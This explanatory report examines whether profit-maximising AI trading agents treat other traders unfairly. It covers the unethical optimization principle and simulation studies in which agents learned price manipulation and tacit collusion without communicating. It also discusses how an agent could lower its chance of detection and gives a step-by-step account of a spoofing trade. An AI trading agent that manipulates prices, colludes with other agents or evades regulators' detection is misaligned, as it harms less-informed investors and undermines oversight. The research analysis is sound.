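Charging each customer the most they will pay does worst on fairness, yet it can be the most efficient of the four practices. When the single seller had to charge Ann and Ben the same price, it made the most profit by selling only to Ann, which wasted a fifth of the possible gain. If the seller can charge Ann 99 and Ben 69, both buy and the total gain reaches the full 50, but the seller keeps 48 and the buyers get 1 each. An agent that learned to do this would raise both its owner's profit and the market's allocative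 efficiency, but most people would still think the practice unfair.

### Do traders owe each other anything more?

A sceptic will say that none of this matters between informed, consenting traders, who owe each other only honesty and obedience to the law. There is a good argument for this. A dealer is normally free not to trade. If it does trade, the customer knowingly agrees to the terms and is better off than if the dealer had refused. It seems strange that the dealer could wrong the customer by making them better off, when it would have done no wrong by refusing to trade. Philosophers call this the nonworseness problem.

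American law has sometimes taken a similar view. Vincent Chiarella worked for a financial printer, where he deciphered the coded names of companies about to receive takeover bids and bought their shares. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour because he had no relationship of trust with the sellers, and it said that market participants have no general duty to avoid trading on confidential information. Two of the dissenting judges thought it inherently unfair to trade on information that others could not obtain.

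Being free to refuse a deal does not settle which terms are fair if the deal goes ahead. The sceptic's argument assumes that anyone free to refuse a deal is also free to make it on any terms the other side accepts, but this is not always true. A shopkeeper is free to stay closed, but one who opens may not charge customers more because of their race, even if they are willing to pay.

The appeal to the law is also less neutral than it looks. Statman (2004) notes in *Fairness Outside the Cocoon* that a community's rules of fairness often become law, and warns finance professionals that ignoring them is risky. Customers may act sooner than legislators. In the Canadian surveys, 68% said they would switch to a chemist five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices when a competitor had to close temporarily. But this commercial reason to be fair disappears whenever customers can't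 tell what the seller is doing.

The sceptic's argument is most convincing when two professional firms trade a widely held share, since each can study the same accounts and go elsewhere for a better price. It is much weaker when a private investor relies on one dealer for a quote, because the investor may be neither well informed nor free to shop around.

### What the designer has to decide

An instruction to "trade fairly" leaves all of these choices to the trading agent's designer. Under equal prices, the agent would charge Ann and Ben the same, while under equal shares it would charge Ann 80 and Ben 65. Researchers have turned several notions of fairness into mathematical criteria, but a firm still has to decide which one it wants.

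The choice of fairness standard also determines what the agent or its supervisor needs to know. A supervisor can check much of procedural fairness from the agent's orders and messages, but identifying spoofing, which market-abuse rules also forbid, depends on knowing what the agent intended. Equal shares require knowing how much each customer values the good, which customers have good reason to hide. Dual entitlement requires a record of past prices and the firm's current costs. To avoid exploitation in Wertheimer's sense, the agent needs to estimate the competitive price, and it can't use the going rate if the other agents have learned not to compete.

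## The argument that maximising return favours unfair strategies

A firm that never chooses a fairness standard still gets an agent that treats other traders in one way or another. Critics argue that it will tend to treat them unfairly, because of what its training rewards:

1. The agent's objective contains only return.
2. Some of the strategies open to the agent earn more because they are unfair.
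3. Training searches for strategies with high returns and tends to find them.
4. Nothing in the objective distinguishes fair ways of earning a return from unfair ones.
5. The agent therefore tends to choose unfair strategies, even if they are a small minority of those available.

Nobody has to want this result. The firm may be entirely honest and still get it.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true of the usual reward, which counts only profit, transaction costs and risk. It is false if the designer adds a term for anything else, so the argument applies only to agents with the usual kind of reward.

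There is good evidence that unfair strategies can be profitable. *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016) reproduces the British regulator's record of a spoofing trade by Michael Coscia. He placed an order to buy 17 contracts at 115.86. In less than a quarter of a second, he added three orders to sell a total of 261 contracts, each at a lower price than the last. Other traders sold him the 17 contracts, and 0.023 seconds later he began cancelling the sell orders. He then did the same in the other direction and sold 17 contracts at 115.88. The whole sequence took 0.609 seconds.

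Unfair strategies can also lose money. If the market had suddenly risen, other traders might have bought some of the 261 contracts that Coscia did not want to sell. Many fair strategies, such as doing better research, are very profitable. But the argument depends only on unfair strategies being common among the most profitable ones.

Training does not always find the most profitable strategy. Gufler and colleagues' agents learned about price impact only imperfectly, and an agent that explores at random will rarely discover spoofing, which requires placing orders, waiting and cancelling them in the right sequence. The argument is therefore weaker for simple agents than for capable ones.

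The fourth premise follows almost directly from the first, since a given profit brings the same reward however the agent made it. EPFL's *Ethics and AI* attributes the problem to an AI's lack of moral sense, which leaves it unable to tell ethical strategies from unethical ones. This claim is too strong for a language model, which has learned a great deal about what people consider unfair, but an instruction to maximise profit does not require it to use that knowledge. Other terms in the reward may discourage some unfair strategies by accident. For example, a penalty for risk makes large fake orders less attractive because someone might accept them.

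Even if all four premises are true, they don't show how strongly maximising return favours unfair strategies. If one strategy in a hundred is unfair, the agent might choose an unfair one 1% of the time or nearly always.

### The unethical optimization principle

In *An unethical optimization principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) used probability theory to work out how strongly maximising return favours unethical strategies. Their principle is that, under mild conditions, an AI maximising risk-adjusted return is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy unless its objective allows sufficiently for the risk of doing so.

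In their model, the AI picks the strategy s with the highest apparent return, A(s). Some strategies also have a cost that the AI does not know about, C(s), which covers the fines, compensation or boycotts that may follow if people find out. Beale and colleagues call a strategy unethical if C(s) is greater than zero. The true return is then

T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s)

where Q(s) covers every other error in the forecast. They give the example of motor insurance, where a strategy is a rule for turning a customer's details into a quote. In 2018 a British newspaper reported that several insurers quoted appreciably more for a "Mohammed Smith" than for a "John Smith" whose other details were identical. A pricing system might adopt such a rule because its apparent return is high, although the company could later face lawsuits and lose customers.

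Let η be the share of available strategies that are unethical, and p_U the probability that the AI picks one. The unethical odds ratio, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), compares the AI's choice with a random choice:

Υ = [p_U / (1 − p_U)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

If Υ is 1, the AI is no more likely to pick an unethical strategy than if it chose at random. If 5% of strategies are unethical and Υ is 10, the odds of picking an unethical one rise from 1:19 to 10:19, so the probability p_U is about 34%.

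### An invented example

Suppose that one strategy in a hundred is unethical. The returns of ethical strategies follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the share that earn more than x is e^(−x). About 37% earn more than 1, and 5% earn more than 3. The returns of unethical strategies also follow an exponential distribution, but with mean 1.5, so the share that earn more than x is e^(−x/1.5). The agent draws a large number of strategies independently at random and picks the one with the highest return.

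Call the numbers of ethical and unethical strategies nE and nU. The probability that every ethical strategy earns less than x is very close to exp(−nE e^(−x)). Now let t stand for nU e^(−x/1.5), the number of unethical strategies one would expect to find above x. Averaging over all the places where the best unethical return might fall gives

p_U = ∫ exp(−t − c t^1.5) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, where c = nE / nU^1.5

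The results depend heavily on how many strategies the agent examines:

| Strategies examined | Typical best ethical return | How much likelier an unethical strategy is to exceed it | Probability that the best strategy is unethical | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 10 times | 9% | 9 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 100 times | 53% | 110 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 1,000 times | 96% | 2,400 |

The share of unethical strategies is 1% in every row, but the return needed to come first rises with the number of strategies. Each unethical strategy is e^(x/3) times as likely as an ethical one to earn more than x, and this advantage grows with x. With a million strategies, the advantage at the return needed to come first is about 100 to 1. This roughly cancels the 99 to 1 majority of ethical strategies, so the top strategy is about equally likely to be ethical or unethical.

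### Thin tails and fat tails

The growing advantage depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very high returns become rare. Exponential and normal (bell-curve) distributions have thin tails. Under a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail, the share of strategies earning more than x is x^(−ν). If the tail index ν is 3, doubling x cuts this share to one-eighth, whatever the value of x.

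If unethical returns are again 1.5 times as large, an unethical strategy is 1.5³, or 3.375, times as likely as an ethical one to exceed any given high return. This advantage stays the same however high the return is, so examining more strategies does not increase it. Beale and colleagues show that with Pareto tails the odds ratio settles at

Υ* = (1 + γ)^ν

where γ is the proportional increase in the spread of unethical returns, here 0.5. The probability of an unethical choice then stays near 3.3% however many strategies the agent examines. That is still more than three times the 1% share, but the agent nearly always picks an ethical strategy.

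With normally distributed returns, Υ grows without limit if unethical strategies have a higher average return or a wider spread. With exponential returns, only a wider spread has this effect. The risk can still be large when returns have fat tails, as a tail index of 7 with the same 0.5 increase in spread gives an odds ratio of about 17. The formula applies only when ethical and unethical returns have equally fat tails. If the unethical returns have the fatter tail, the probability of an unethical choice approaches 100% as the search grows.

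The preprint *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) also simulates 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical. When returns were normally distributed and the unethical strategies had a higher average return and a 20% wider spread, the best strategy was unethical in 87% of runs. With a somewhat fatter-tailed distribution, it was unethical in 50%. In the normal case, an average of 39% of the 200 best strategies were unethical, so the bias was much stronger at the very top.

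A supervisor can use this bias to find unethical strategies. In Imperial College London's *New mathematical principle used to prevent AI from making unethical decisions*, MacKay, one of the four researchers, suggests inspecting the strategies that optimisation ranks highest, because a disproportionate number of them should be unethical. Checking 200 strategies by hand is feasible, even if checking 10,000 may not be.

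### What the principle takes for granted

The mathematics shows how search magnifies an advantage that unethical strategies already have. Beale and colleagues derive that advantage from the assumption that ethical and unethical strategies are equally good once the owner has paid any penalties. An unethical strategy with an expected penalty of £20 must then look £20 better before penalties are deducted. Penalties also vary from one strategy to another, which tends to widen the spread of apparent returns.

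This assumption may be wrong. A program that posted misleading orders at random times would probably just lose money. If returns were thin-tailed and ethical strategies had the wider spread, a longer search would make an unethical choice less likely. But unethical strategies don't have to be more profitable on average to be chosen. If most attempts at manipulation fail but a few are extremely profitable, those few can still have the highest returns.

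Treating strategies as independent random draws is also unrealistic. A market maker that could charge a spread of 2.00p or 2.01p does not have two separate chances of finding something very profitable. Beale and colleagues acknowledge that similar strategies often have similar payoffs, and they suggest a way to estimate the number of effectively independent strategies in their preprint. That number matters a great deal when tails are thin. If the billion strategies in the invented example amounted to only a thousand independent ones, the probability of an unethical choice would be 9% instead of 96%.

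A reinforcement learner improves its current strategy in small steps rather than comparing all possible strategies, so it may settle on one that is merely better than its neighbours. Whether it ends up with an unfair strategy depends on whether there is one nearby. The preprint suggests that there usually is, because a small change could probably make any ethical strategy more profitable while making it unethical. This is plausible for a market maker, which could widen its spread whenever a customer has nowhere else to go. It is harder to think of such a change for an agent that buys a broad range of shares and holds them for years.

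Defining "unethical" by the risk of penalties creates a different problem. This definition works for spoofing, which regulators punish. But it also makes charging Ann 99 and Ben 69 ethical if nobody finds out, and lending to an unpopular minority unethical if customers boycott the bank for it.

The calculations still work if "unethical" means "unfair" by some other standard, but the penalty then no longer explains why unfair strategies would look more profitable. Some kinds of unfairness would look more profitable simply because, when the total gain from a trade is fixed, whatever the agent takes from the other side adds to its owner's profit.

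### When agents take more initiative

More capable agents have more strategies available to them. Wellman describes four increasingly aggressive levels of behaviour for an arbitrage agent. At the first, the agent only looks for price gaps between markets. At the second, it widens those gaps by moving the market, for example by spoofing. At the third, it creates new gaps, perhaps by inventing financial instruments. At the fourth, it subverts the market itself, and Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, mentions that it might hack accounts to report false events.

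A price gap is worth the same to the agent whether it found the gap or created it. The difference matters a lot to everyone else, because trading on an existing gap brings the two prices together, whereas an agent must first push the prices apart to create a gap.

In a 2017 essay on the ethics of autonomous trading agents, Wellman and Uday Rajan argued that more competent agents will need clearer legal and ethical limits. In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, their introduction to the journal issue containing the essay, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge note that regulators already find it hard to distinguish legitimate innovation from manipulation. The distinction depends largely on what a trader intended, and it is unclear what would count as an intention in a program. They also observe that Wellman and Rajan take the existing financial system for granted. Someone who shares Lodhi's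 view of high-frequency trading might object even to an agent that only looks for price gaps.

In 2016 Wellman listed whether programs could learn manipulation by themselves as an open question, which researchers have since tested in simulated markets.

### Val and Flo

Hall used two imaginary agents to show that profit-seeking can have very different effects on a market. The first, Val, learns from past prices and economic data what an asset is worth, then buys when the price is below that value and sells when it is above. If a share worth £12 costs £10, Val buys, which pushes the price towards £12. Hall calls £12 the "fair price", meaning a price that reflects all available information. Val therefore improves informational efficiency, which is separate from whether it treats anyone fairly.

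The second agent, Flo, studies the behaviour of other traders. Suppose it predicts that a fund will soon have to sell a large number of the same £10 shares. Flo sells first, waits for the price to fall to £9.50 and buys back, making 50p a share. Its own selling helps to push the price further from £12.

Hall worried that Flo might go further and learn that turbulent markets offer the largest profits. It would then have an incentive to make a shock worse, and people might not notice this on an ordinary day. Several agents like Flo might also learn to cooperate instead of competing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) likewise says that AI could make markets more efficient but also lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks. Treasury Today quotes the report's warning that models might learn to make stressful events more likely because they profit from them.

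Hall presents this as a thought experiment about future agents, not a description of current trading. Val has problems too. It could react badly to unfamiliar data, and many agents like it might all sell at once. But the comparison shows why the premise that unfair strategies pay better needs checking case by case. Val and Flo both maximise return but have learned to trade on different information. A designer could try to build only agents like Val by withholding data about other traders. Hall admits, though, that real trading mixes the two styles, and an agent with access to both kinds of information would use whichever made more money.

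### Pricing in the penalties

One reply to the argument is that a firm that cares about long-term profit should include fines and lost customers as costs in the agent's objective. Maximising return would then steer the agent away from unfair strategies. Beale and colleagues partly agree, since their principle exempts objectives that allow sufficiently for the risk. They also show that ignoring this risk can be expensive, as Western banks' penalties for misconduct came to $276 billion by 2019, including $62 billion over payment protection insurance, which banks sold alongside loans.

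Maximising profit discourages unfair treatment best when customers notice it and leave, because the agent then loses money. It works less well for hidden misconduct. Suppose a misleading strategy earns £10,000 and has a 2% chance of a £200,000 fine. The expected fine is £4,000, so an agent that takes it into account would still gain £6,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed £500,000 to make the strategy unprofitable on average.

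The agent can also reduce the expected fine by becoming harder to catch. Cutting the chance of detection from 2% to 0.5% lowers it by £3,000, which raises the expected return as much as £3,000 of extra profit would. Hall proposed training agents on the regulators' rules, and also wanted tests of whether an agent values compliance itself or only "not getting caught".

Penalties are hard to predict, because a strategy that nobody has used before has no record of fines. They also arrive late. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fine ten steps away counts for only 35% of its value, and a fine a million orders away counts for practically nothing. The designer can avoid the delay by subtracting the expected fine from the reward immediately, but only if the system detects the misconduct when it happens.

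The law may impose no penalty. According to Michigan News Source, Wellman told the US Senate in 2023 that existing laws generally assume that people make the decisions. If spoofing requires an intention to cancel orders, a firm might argue that nobody had that intention. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* argues that European market-abuse law can fail to deter manipulation by AI or to make wrongdoers bear its costs. If so, the expected fine would be low, and including it in the agent's return would change little.

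Unfair treatment has an expected penalty of zero if it is legal and customers never discover it. A firm could still penalise its agent for such treatment, but the firm would then be giving up profit for fairness, and the agent would no longer be maximising return alone.

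## Manipulation and collusion learned by trading agents

In simulated markets, agents rewarded only for profit have learned both to manipulate prices and to collude. The experiments differ in how much help the researchers gave the agents. An experiment that lets agents choose an action labelled "spoof" tests whether spoofing is profitable. Agents that can only buy and sell have to discover a harmful strategy by themselves, which is closer to the question Wellman left open in 2016.

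### Early experiments on manipulation

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) gave a trader the option to manipulate the market. The trader held two kinds of contract in a rising market and wanted to reach a target level of growth while paying as little as possible in transaction costs. The paper represented the problem as a small grid, where each square was a portfolio and buying or selling a contract moved the trader to the next square. One square was blocked because too few people were willing to trade the contract involved.

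Each honest action had a manipulative version. For example, "manipulative buy" meant placing a large fake sell order, cancelling it and then buying at a better price. In the model, spoofing moved the obstacle and opened another route to the target. In an illustration with 1995 prices for two American share indexes, the manipulative strategy earned more than honest trading or holding the contracts. But Martínez-Miranda and colleagues had defined spoofing in advance and assumed that it worked, so the learner only had to find out when it was worthwhile. The experiment is therefore evidence about the incentive to spoof, not about whether an agent would discover spoofing on its own.

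*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm discovered a pump-and-dump strategy, buying to push the price up and then selling at the higher price. A genetic algorithm tries many candidate strategies, keeps the most successful and varies them to produce the next generation. Mizuta had not given the algorithm pump-and-dump as an option, but his artificial market included trend followers, who buy when the price is rising, and the strategy would work on them.

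### Making money from one's own price impact

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether a reinforcement learner could discover manipulation. Their simulated market has one asset, and a formula sets how the agent's orders move its price:

new price = old price ± θ|v|^δ + random change

Here v is the number of shares traded, θ sets the strength of the effect, and the sign is plus for a purchase and minus for a sale. The exponent δ sets how quickly the effect grows with order size. The agent also pays a temporary cost, which makes large orders more expensive per share but does not change the market price.

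Tsaknaki and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so an order for 20 shares moves the price only 1.35 times as far as an order for one share. Suppose a share starts at £10.00 and buying one lifts the price by 1p. Leaving random changes aside, an agent that buys one share in each of 20 steps pays £201.90 and takes the price to £10.20. Even if it then sells all 20 at once for 5p a share less than the market price, it receives £203.00 and makes £1.10. The sale lowers the price by only 1.35p, so the price ends near £10.19 although nothing about the company has changed.

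The agent had 21 steps to make a round trip, starting and finishing with no shares. Prices had no trend of their own, so it could expect to profit only from its own effect on the price, not from honest trading. This makes any success easy to interpret, but the experiment can show only whether a learner can find manipulation, not whether it would prefer manipulation to an honest profit. The market also had no other traders to mislead, because the formula took their place.

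The learner was a pair of neural networks that received only the time, the price and the agent's current holding. At each step it could buy or sell up to 15 shares, and no action was labelled as manipulation. At first it bought and sold roughly at random. By the end of 500 training episodes it had settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything in the last step, as in the example.

The reward partly explains this pattern. Its price term credited the agent for buying, so even an agent that looked only one step ahead would have bought until the round-trip rule forced it to sell. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of that term, the agent learned to sell first and buy back at the end. Both strategies are profitable in this market, but the agent's preference between them came from how the researchers wrote the reward.

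### Calm markets and volatile ones

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared the learner with a rival that was given the correct price formula but not the numbers in it. The rival estimated those numbers from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders and then calculated the best round trip. They also ran the same calculation with the true numbers. The table gives the average cash at the end of 1,000 test runs, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money. The rival's figures are averages over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

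| Volatility | Learner, 500 episodes | Rival, 500 orders | Rival, 5,000 orders | Calculation with true numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |
| Intermediate (0.0030) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| Low (0.0020) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |

At high volatility, random price changes were much larger than the effect of the agent's own orders. Both the learner's average of 11 and the 48 from the calculation with true numbers could easily have been due to chance.

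At intermediate volatility, the learner made a small profit that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. With 500 orders to learn from, the rival's errors in estimating the formula made it lose money. With 5,000, it roughly broke even, and only 5% of its repetitions gave a result significantly different from zero, about what chance would produce. The learner did better because it didn't have to estimate the formula. At low volatility, the rival with 5,000 orders could estimate the formula well and earned more than the learner.

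These results are limited evidence about real markets. Tsaknaki and colleagues based the "high" volatility on Microsoft's shares in April 2018, and the intermediate level is less than a fifth of that. The learner therefore manipulated successfully only in markets much calmer than the real one. They also averaged the rival's results over many repetitions but not the learner's, so a lucky training run could have made the learner's results look better than they should. The profit also depends on the curved price formula, because the profitable position shrinks as δ approaches 1. Tsaknaki and colleagues claim only that a learner can find an opportunity for manipulation that already exists in the market.

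### Why competing speculators might hold back

Collusion needs no misleading orders, only restraint. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied it in a simulated market with four kinds of participant:

- Two speculators know what the asset is really worth.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts, for reasons such as needing cash.
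- Information-insensitive investors know only what the asset is usually worth, and they sell when the price is above that and buy when it is below. They could be private investors who trade on price charts, or pension funds hedging a risk.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, cannot tell them apart, and sets the price.

In each period they trade a new asset with a new value. Suppose the usual value is £10, this asset is really worth £13, and each share the speculators buy lifts the price by 1p. Leaving the noise traders aside, the speculators' profits depend on how hard they compete:

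| | Shares bought by each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 100 | £12.00 | £100 |
| Both hold back, like a cartel | 75 | £11.50 | £112.50 |
| One breaks ranks | 112 and 75 | £11.87 | £127 and £85 |

The speculators earn the most in total if they both buy less, because the price then stays further below £13. But each could earn more by buying extra while the other doesn't. They will keep buying less only if something deters them from buying extra, or if they don't notice that it would earn them more.

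Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning agents, which had no way of communicating and received only their own trading profits as a reward. Each agent's state consisted of the current value of the asset, together with the previous period's value and price. It could choose from 15 order sizes, none of them labelled as collusion. To measure the result, Dou and colleagues calculated

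score = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the agents earn as much as a cartel would. In the example, a profit of £110 would score 0.8.

### Punishment when prices are clear

When there was little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, the agents scored about 0.75 on average. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

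They achieved this with a price-trigger strategy. Each agent held back as long as the previous price was consistent with both holding back, and traded aggressively if it was too extreme. In the example, a price of £11.50 for an asset worth £13 fits two restrained speculators, while £11.87 suggests that one of them bought more. Both then trade aggressively in the next period and earn less, which makes breaking ranks a bad bargain. Human cartels can work in the same way, but these agents never reasoned about each other. Dou and colleagues explain how ordinary Q-learning could lead them there:

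1. Early in training, the agents choose mostly at random. Aggressive orders do better on average against a rival that behaves randomly, so their table entries become the highest.
2. As exploration fades, both agents trade aggressively all the time, which produces extreme prices and low profits. The entries for the periods that follow extreme prices fall.
3. Trading aggressively after a moderate price leads to one of these poor periods, so the entry for doing so falls too. It eventually drops below the entry for a cautious order, and both agents switch. The higher profits they now earn raise the cautious entry further. After an extreme price, aggressive trading still has the highest entry, and this becomes the punishment.

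The third step depends on the agents caring about future profits. When Dou and colleagues lowered the discount factor, collusion weakened.

A score of 0.75 is not by itself good evidence of collusion. Nearly all of the 15 order sizes lay between the cartel amount and the competitive amount, so even a badly trained agent would usually look restrained. If both speculators in the example always bought 87.5 shares, the middle of that range, each would earn £109.38 and they would score 0.75 without any threat of punishment.

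The tests on trained agents are more convincing. Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order that pushed the price against the speculators. When the order was 0.25% of the size of a speculator's usual order, the agents did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, the agents traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount each time, as one would expect if the price had crossed a trigger. In another test, Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period. That agent gained and its rival lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and both lost.

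They also removed the previous price from the agents' state, and the score fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the agents had been using past prices to sustain collusion. It also supports Gufler and colleagues' decision to prevent collusion by leaving past trading out of the state.

### Caution when prices are noisy

Dou and colleagues prove that when noise trading is heavy, fully rational speculators cannot sustain collusion with a price-trigger strategy, because they can infer little from the price about each other's trades. The learning agents in their study still earned more than the competitive profit in such markets, because they learned to be too cautious.

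Suppose an agent places a large buy order when the noise traders also happen to buy heavily. The price jumps, perhaps above what the asset is worth, and the agent makes a big loss. The table entry for large orders falls sharply, so the agent stops choosing them and the entry stays too low. An unusually large profit has no such lasting effect, because the agent keeps choosing the same order and later results bring the entry back down to a realistic level. This bias is strongest for large orders because their results vary the most. Both agents therefore end up placing smaller orders than a fully informed competitor would.

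Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price triggers. When they forced one agent to trade aggressively for a period in a noisy market, the other did not respond. The agents' behaviour still counts as tacit collusion, but neither was deterring the other.

The narrow range of order sizes is a bigger problem for this result. The example's arithmetic implies that agents that learned nothing and kept choosing sizes at random would score about 0.7, so a high score in a noisy market could come from a failure to learn. Random choice cannot fully explain the result, though, because profits rose as the noise increased and the score reached 0.9 in some settings.

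Better learning would remove much of this caution. With a learning rate close to zero, one unlucky trade hardly changes an entry, and the agents' profits fell close to the competitive level. A firm whose rival uses a crude agent also has a strong incentive to improve its own. Dou and colleagues reply that if both firms did this, both would lose their extra profit. When they let the agents choose their own learning rates, the agents settled on high ones, which kept their learning crude. Firms probably wouldn't do the same, because engineers who notice that an agent is missing profitable trades will want to fix it.

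### Long training and few competitors

Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until no agent had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second, that is about eight months to 1,600 years of continuous trading. Firms can train agents much faster in a simulator, but the agents in this experiment learned by practising against each other. A firm that trains its agent alone does not know which rivals it will meet, and those rivals may change before the agent has adapted to them.

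*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that in nearly all research on learned collusion, every firm uses the same algorithm, and that most studies include only two firms. Economic theory predicts that collusion becomes harder with more competitors, and laboratory experiments with people support this. Other studies of pricing agents suggest that apparent collusion can result from too little exploration or from how the learning rule works.

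Dou and colleagues answer some of these objections. Their two agents still earned more than the competitive profit when they had different learning rates. They also increased the number of speculators from two to nine. In markets with little noise, the score fell once there were four or more, as theory predicts. Their paper is inconsistent about noisy markets, where the theory predicts a fall in the score but the account of the simulations describes a rise. They also suggest that real firms might end up with similar agents because the firms build them on the same underlying models.

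### Who pays for collusion

The speculators' profits came from the other traders. With little noise, each speculator earned an average of about 54, and the information-insensitive investors together lost about 108. The market maker and the noise traders roughly broke even. With much more noise, each speculator still earned about 54, but the information-insensitive investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. When Dou and colleagues raised the noise further, the information-insensitive investors made a small profit and the noise traders lost about 125.

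Most of these losses would occur without collusion, because the speculators know more than everyone else. If their profits in the market with little noise were 10% above the competitive level, they would have earned about 49 each under competition. Collusion would then account for only about 10 of the 108 that the other investors lost.

Collusion also made the market less efficient. Speculators carry information into the price by trading on it, so the price reflects less information when they hold back. In the example, the asset is worth £13, and the price reaches £12 under competition but only £11.50 under a cartel. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by comparing the variation in speculators' orders to the variation in noise traders' orders. If the speculators order a quarter less, as a full cartel would in the example, this measure falls by 44%. Liquidity fell too, meaning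 that random orders left the market maker with a larger position.

These are losses of informational efficiency and liquidity. The model does not measure allocative efficiency, because its traders divide a fixed amount of money and do not value the asset differently. Collusion made prices less accurate and moved money from less informed investors to the speculators. This might be acceptable by a strictly procedural standard, since nobody lied or denied anyone access, but by Wertheimer's competitive-price standard the investors got worse terms than they should have.

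If the speculators competed, the market would be both more efficient and fairer, because the price would be closer to £13 and the other investors would lose less. A designer or regulator who prevented this kind of collusion would reduce the speculators' profits, but would not have to give up efficiency for fairness.

### Speculators that plan ahead

The agents in these collusion experiments used basic Q-learning, which reacts to past outcomes. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, describes experiments in which he, Dou and Ji gave speculators a more advanced form of learning. These speculators also had some built-in structure that helped them anticipate how the market would develop. Goldstein calls this "AI planning".

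Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* summarises the market they faced. It contained a few informed speculators and a group of positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. It also contained arbitrageurs, who would normally correct a wrong price but were limited in what they could do.

Suppose good news raises the value of a share from £10 to £12. The speculators buy together and push the price past £12, and the positive-feedback investors see it rising and buy too. The speculators then sell while the price is still too high, and it falls back to £12. Goldstein reports that the planning agents learned to do this without communicating. They amplified the price rise and then sold in a coordinated way, at the expense of the positive-feedback investors. In his presentation to the forum, Goldstein likened the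 coordinated selling to a crash.

The researchers did not give the agents this strategy as an option but, as in Mizuta's experiment, they included the investors who made it profitable. Knowledge at Wharton's article *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presents the research as showing that AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate such investors. The strategy resembles what Hall feared from Flo, his imaginary agent that profits from predicting other traders.

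This complicates the objection that the agents in these studies are too simple. Collusion through excessive caution depends on crude learning and may disappear as agents improve. But the manipulation that Goldstein describes appeared only when the agents could plan, so it may become more common as they improve. The colluding agents traded too little and left the price short of the asset's value, while the planning agents traded too much and pushed the price beyond it. In both cases the price was less accurate and other investors lost money.

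### Evidence from live markets

Goldstein argues that simulation results carry over well to real markets because people may behave differently when they know they are in a laboratory, but algorithms do not. This addresses only one of the usual worries about experiments. An agent that receives the same inputs will behave the same way, but a real market supplies different inputs. It has many more competitors, rivals change their software, and managers switch off agents that lose money.

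The best field evidence of algorithmic collusion comes from shops and petrol stations rather than exchanges. Dou and colleagues cite a 2023 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and three co-authors as showing that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion and higher prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice as now substantial. But petrol stations are a favourable setting for collusion, because each station displays its price to everyone, including its few local rivals. A speculator has to infer what its rivals did from a price that noise traders also affect. Dou and colleagues say this difference can determine whether price triggers work.

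The evidence from financial markets is thin. Gary Gensler said, while he was chair of the American securities regulator, that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but this was an observation rather than a measurement. Dou and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Shuaiyu Chen, Lin Peng and Dexin Zhou, which suggests that AI-driven strategies earn most of their profits from private investors who trade on price charts. This matches their simulations on who loses, but a single well-informed firm could make the same profits without colluding.

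However, Gufler and colleagues cite several field studies suggesting that machine learning makes share prices more informative, because it extracts information about companies that helps to predict returns. Both effects could be real, since better analysis can bring more information into the market while restrained trading keeps some of it out of the price. The field studies do not separate the two effects.

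Telling them apart would require knowing which traders use which algorithms, and Goldstein notes that researchers do not have this data. They can see orders and prices, but two agents that have learned to hold back may look just like two cautious traders. The lack of proven cases on exchanges is therefore only weak evidence that learned collusion does not happen there.

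## Language-model agents told to maximise profit

The Q-learning agents started with a table of numbers and no concept of fairness. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on many descriptions of fair and unfair deals before it makes its first trade. Developers usually also train it on human feedback, where people compare the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The finished model therefore tends towards honesty and cooperation. The question is whether it still follows those norms when told to maximise profit.

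Most of the evidence comes from simulated shops and factories, not financial markets. But these simulated agents negotiate, set prices and deal with competitors, as trading agents do.

### Fairness before the profit instruction

Economists often use simple games to look for fairness norms. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept £1 out of £100. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray.

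Chen, Lu and Hansen's *Large Language Model Agents as Machini Moralis* compared language models with people in games like these. It found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cooperated more than people do and was insensitive to the payoffs. This is only partly a sign of fairness, because a fair-minded person would still notice whether cooperating cost £1 or £1,000. The model may simply have tended to be agreeable.

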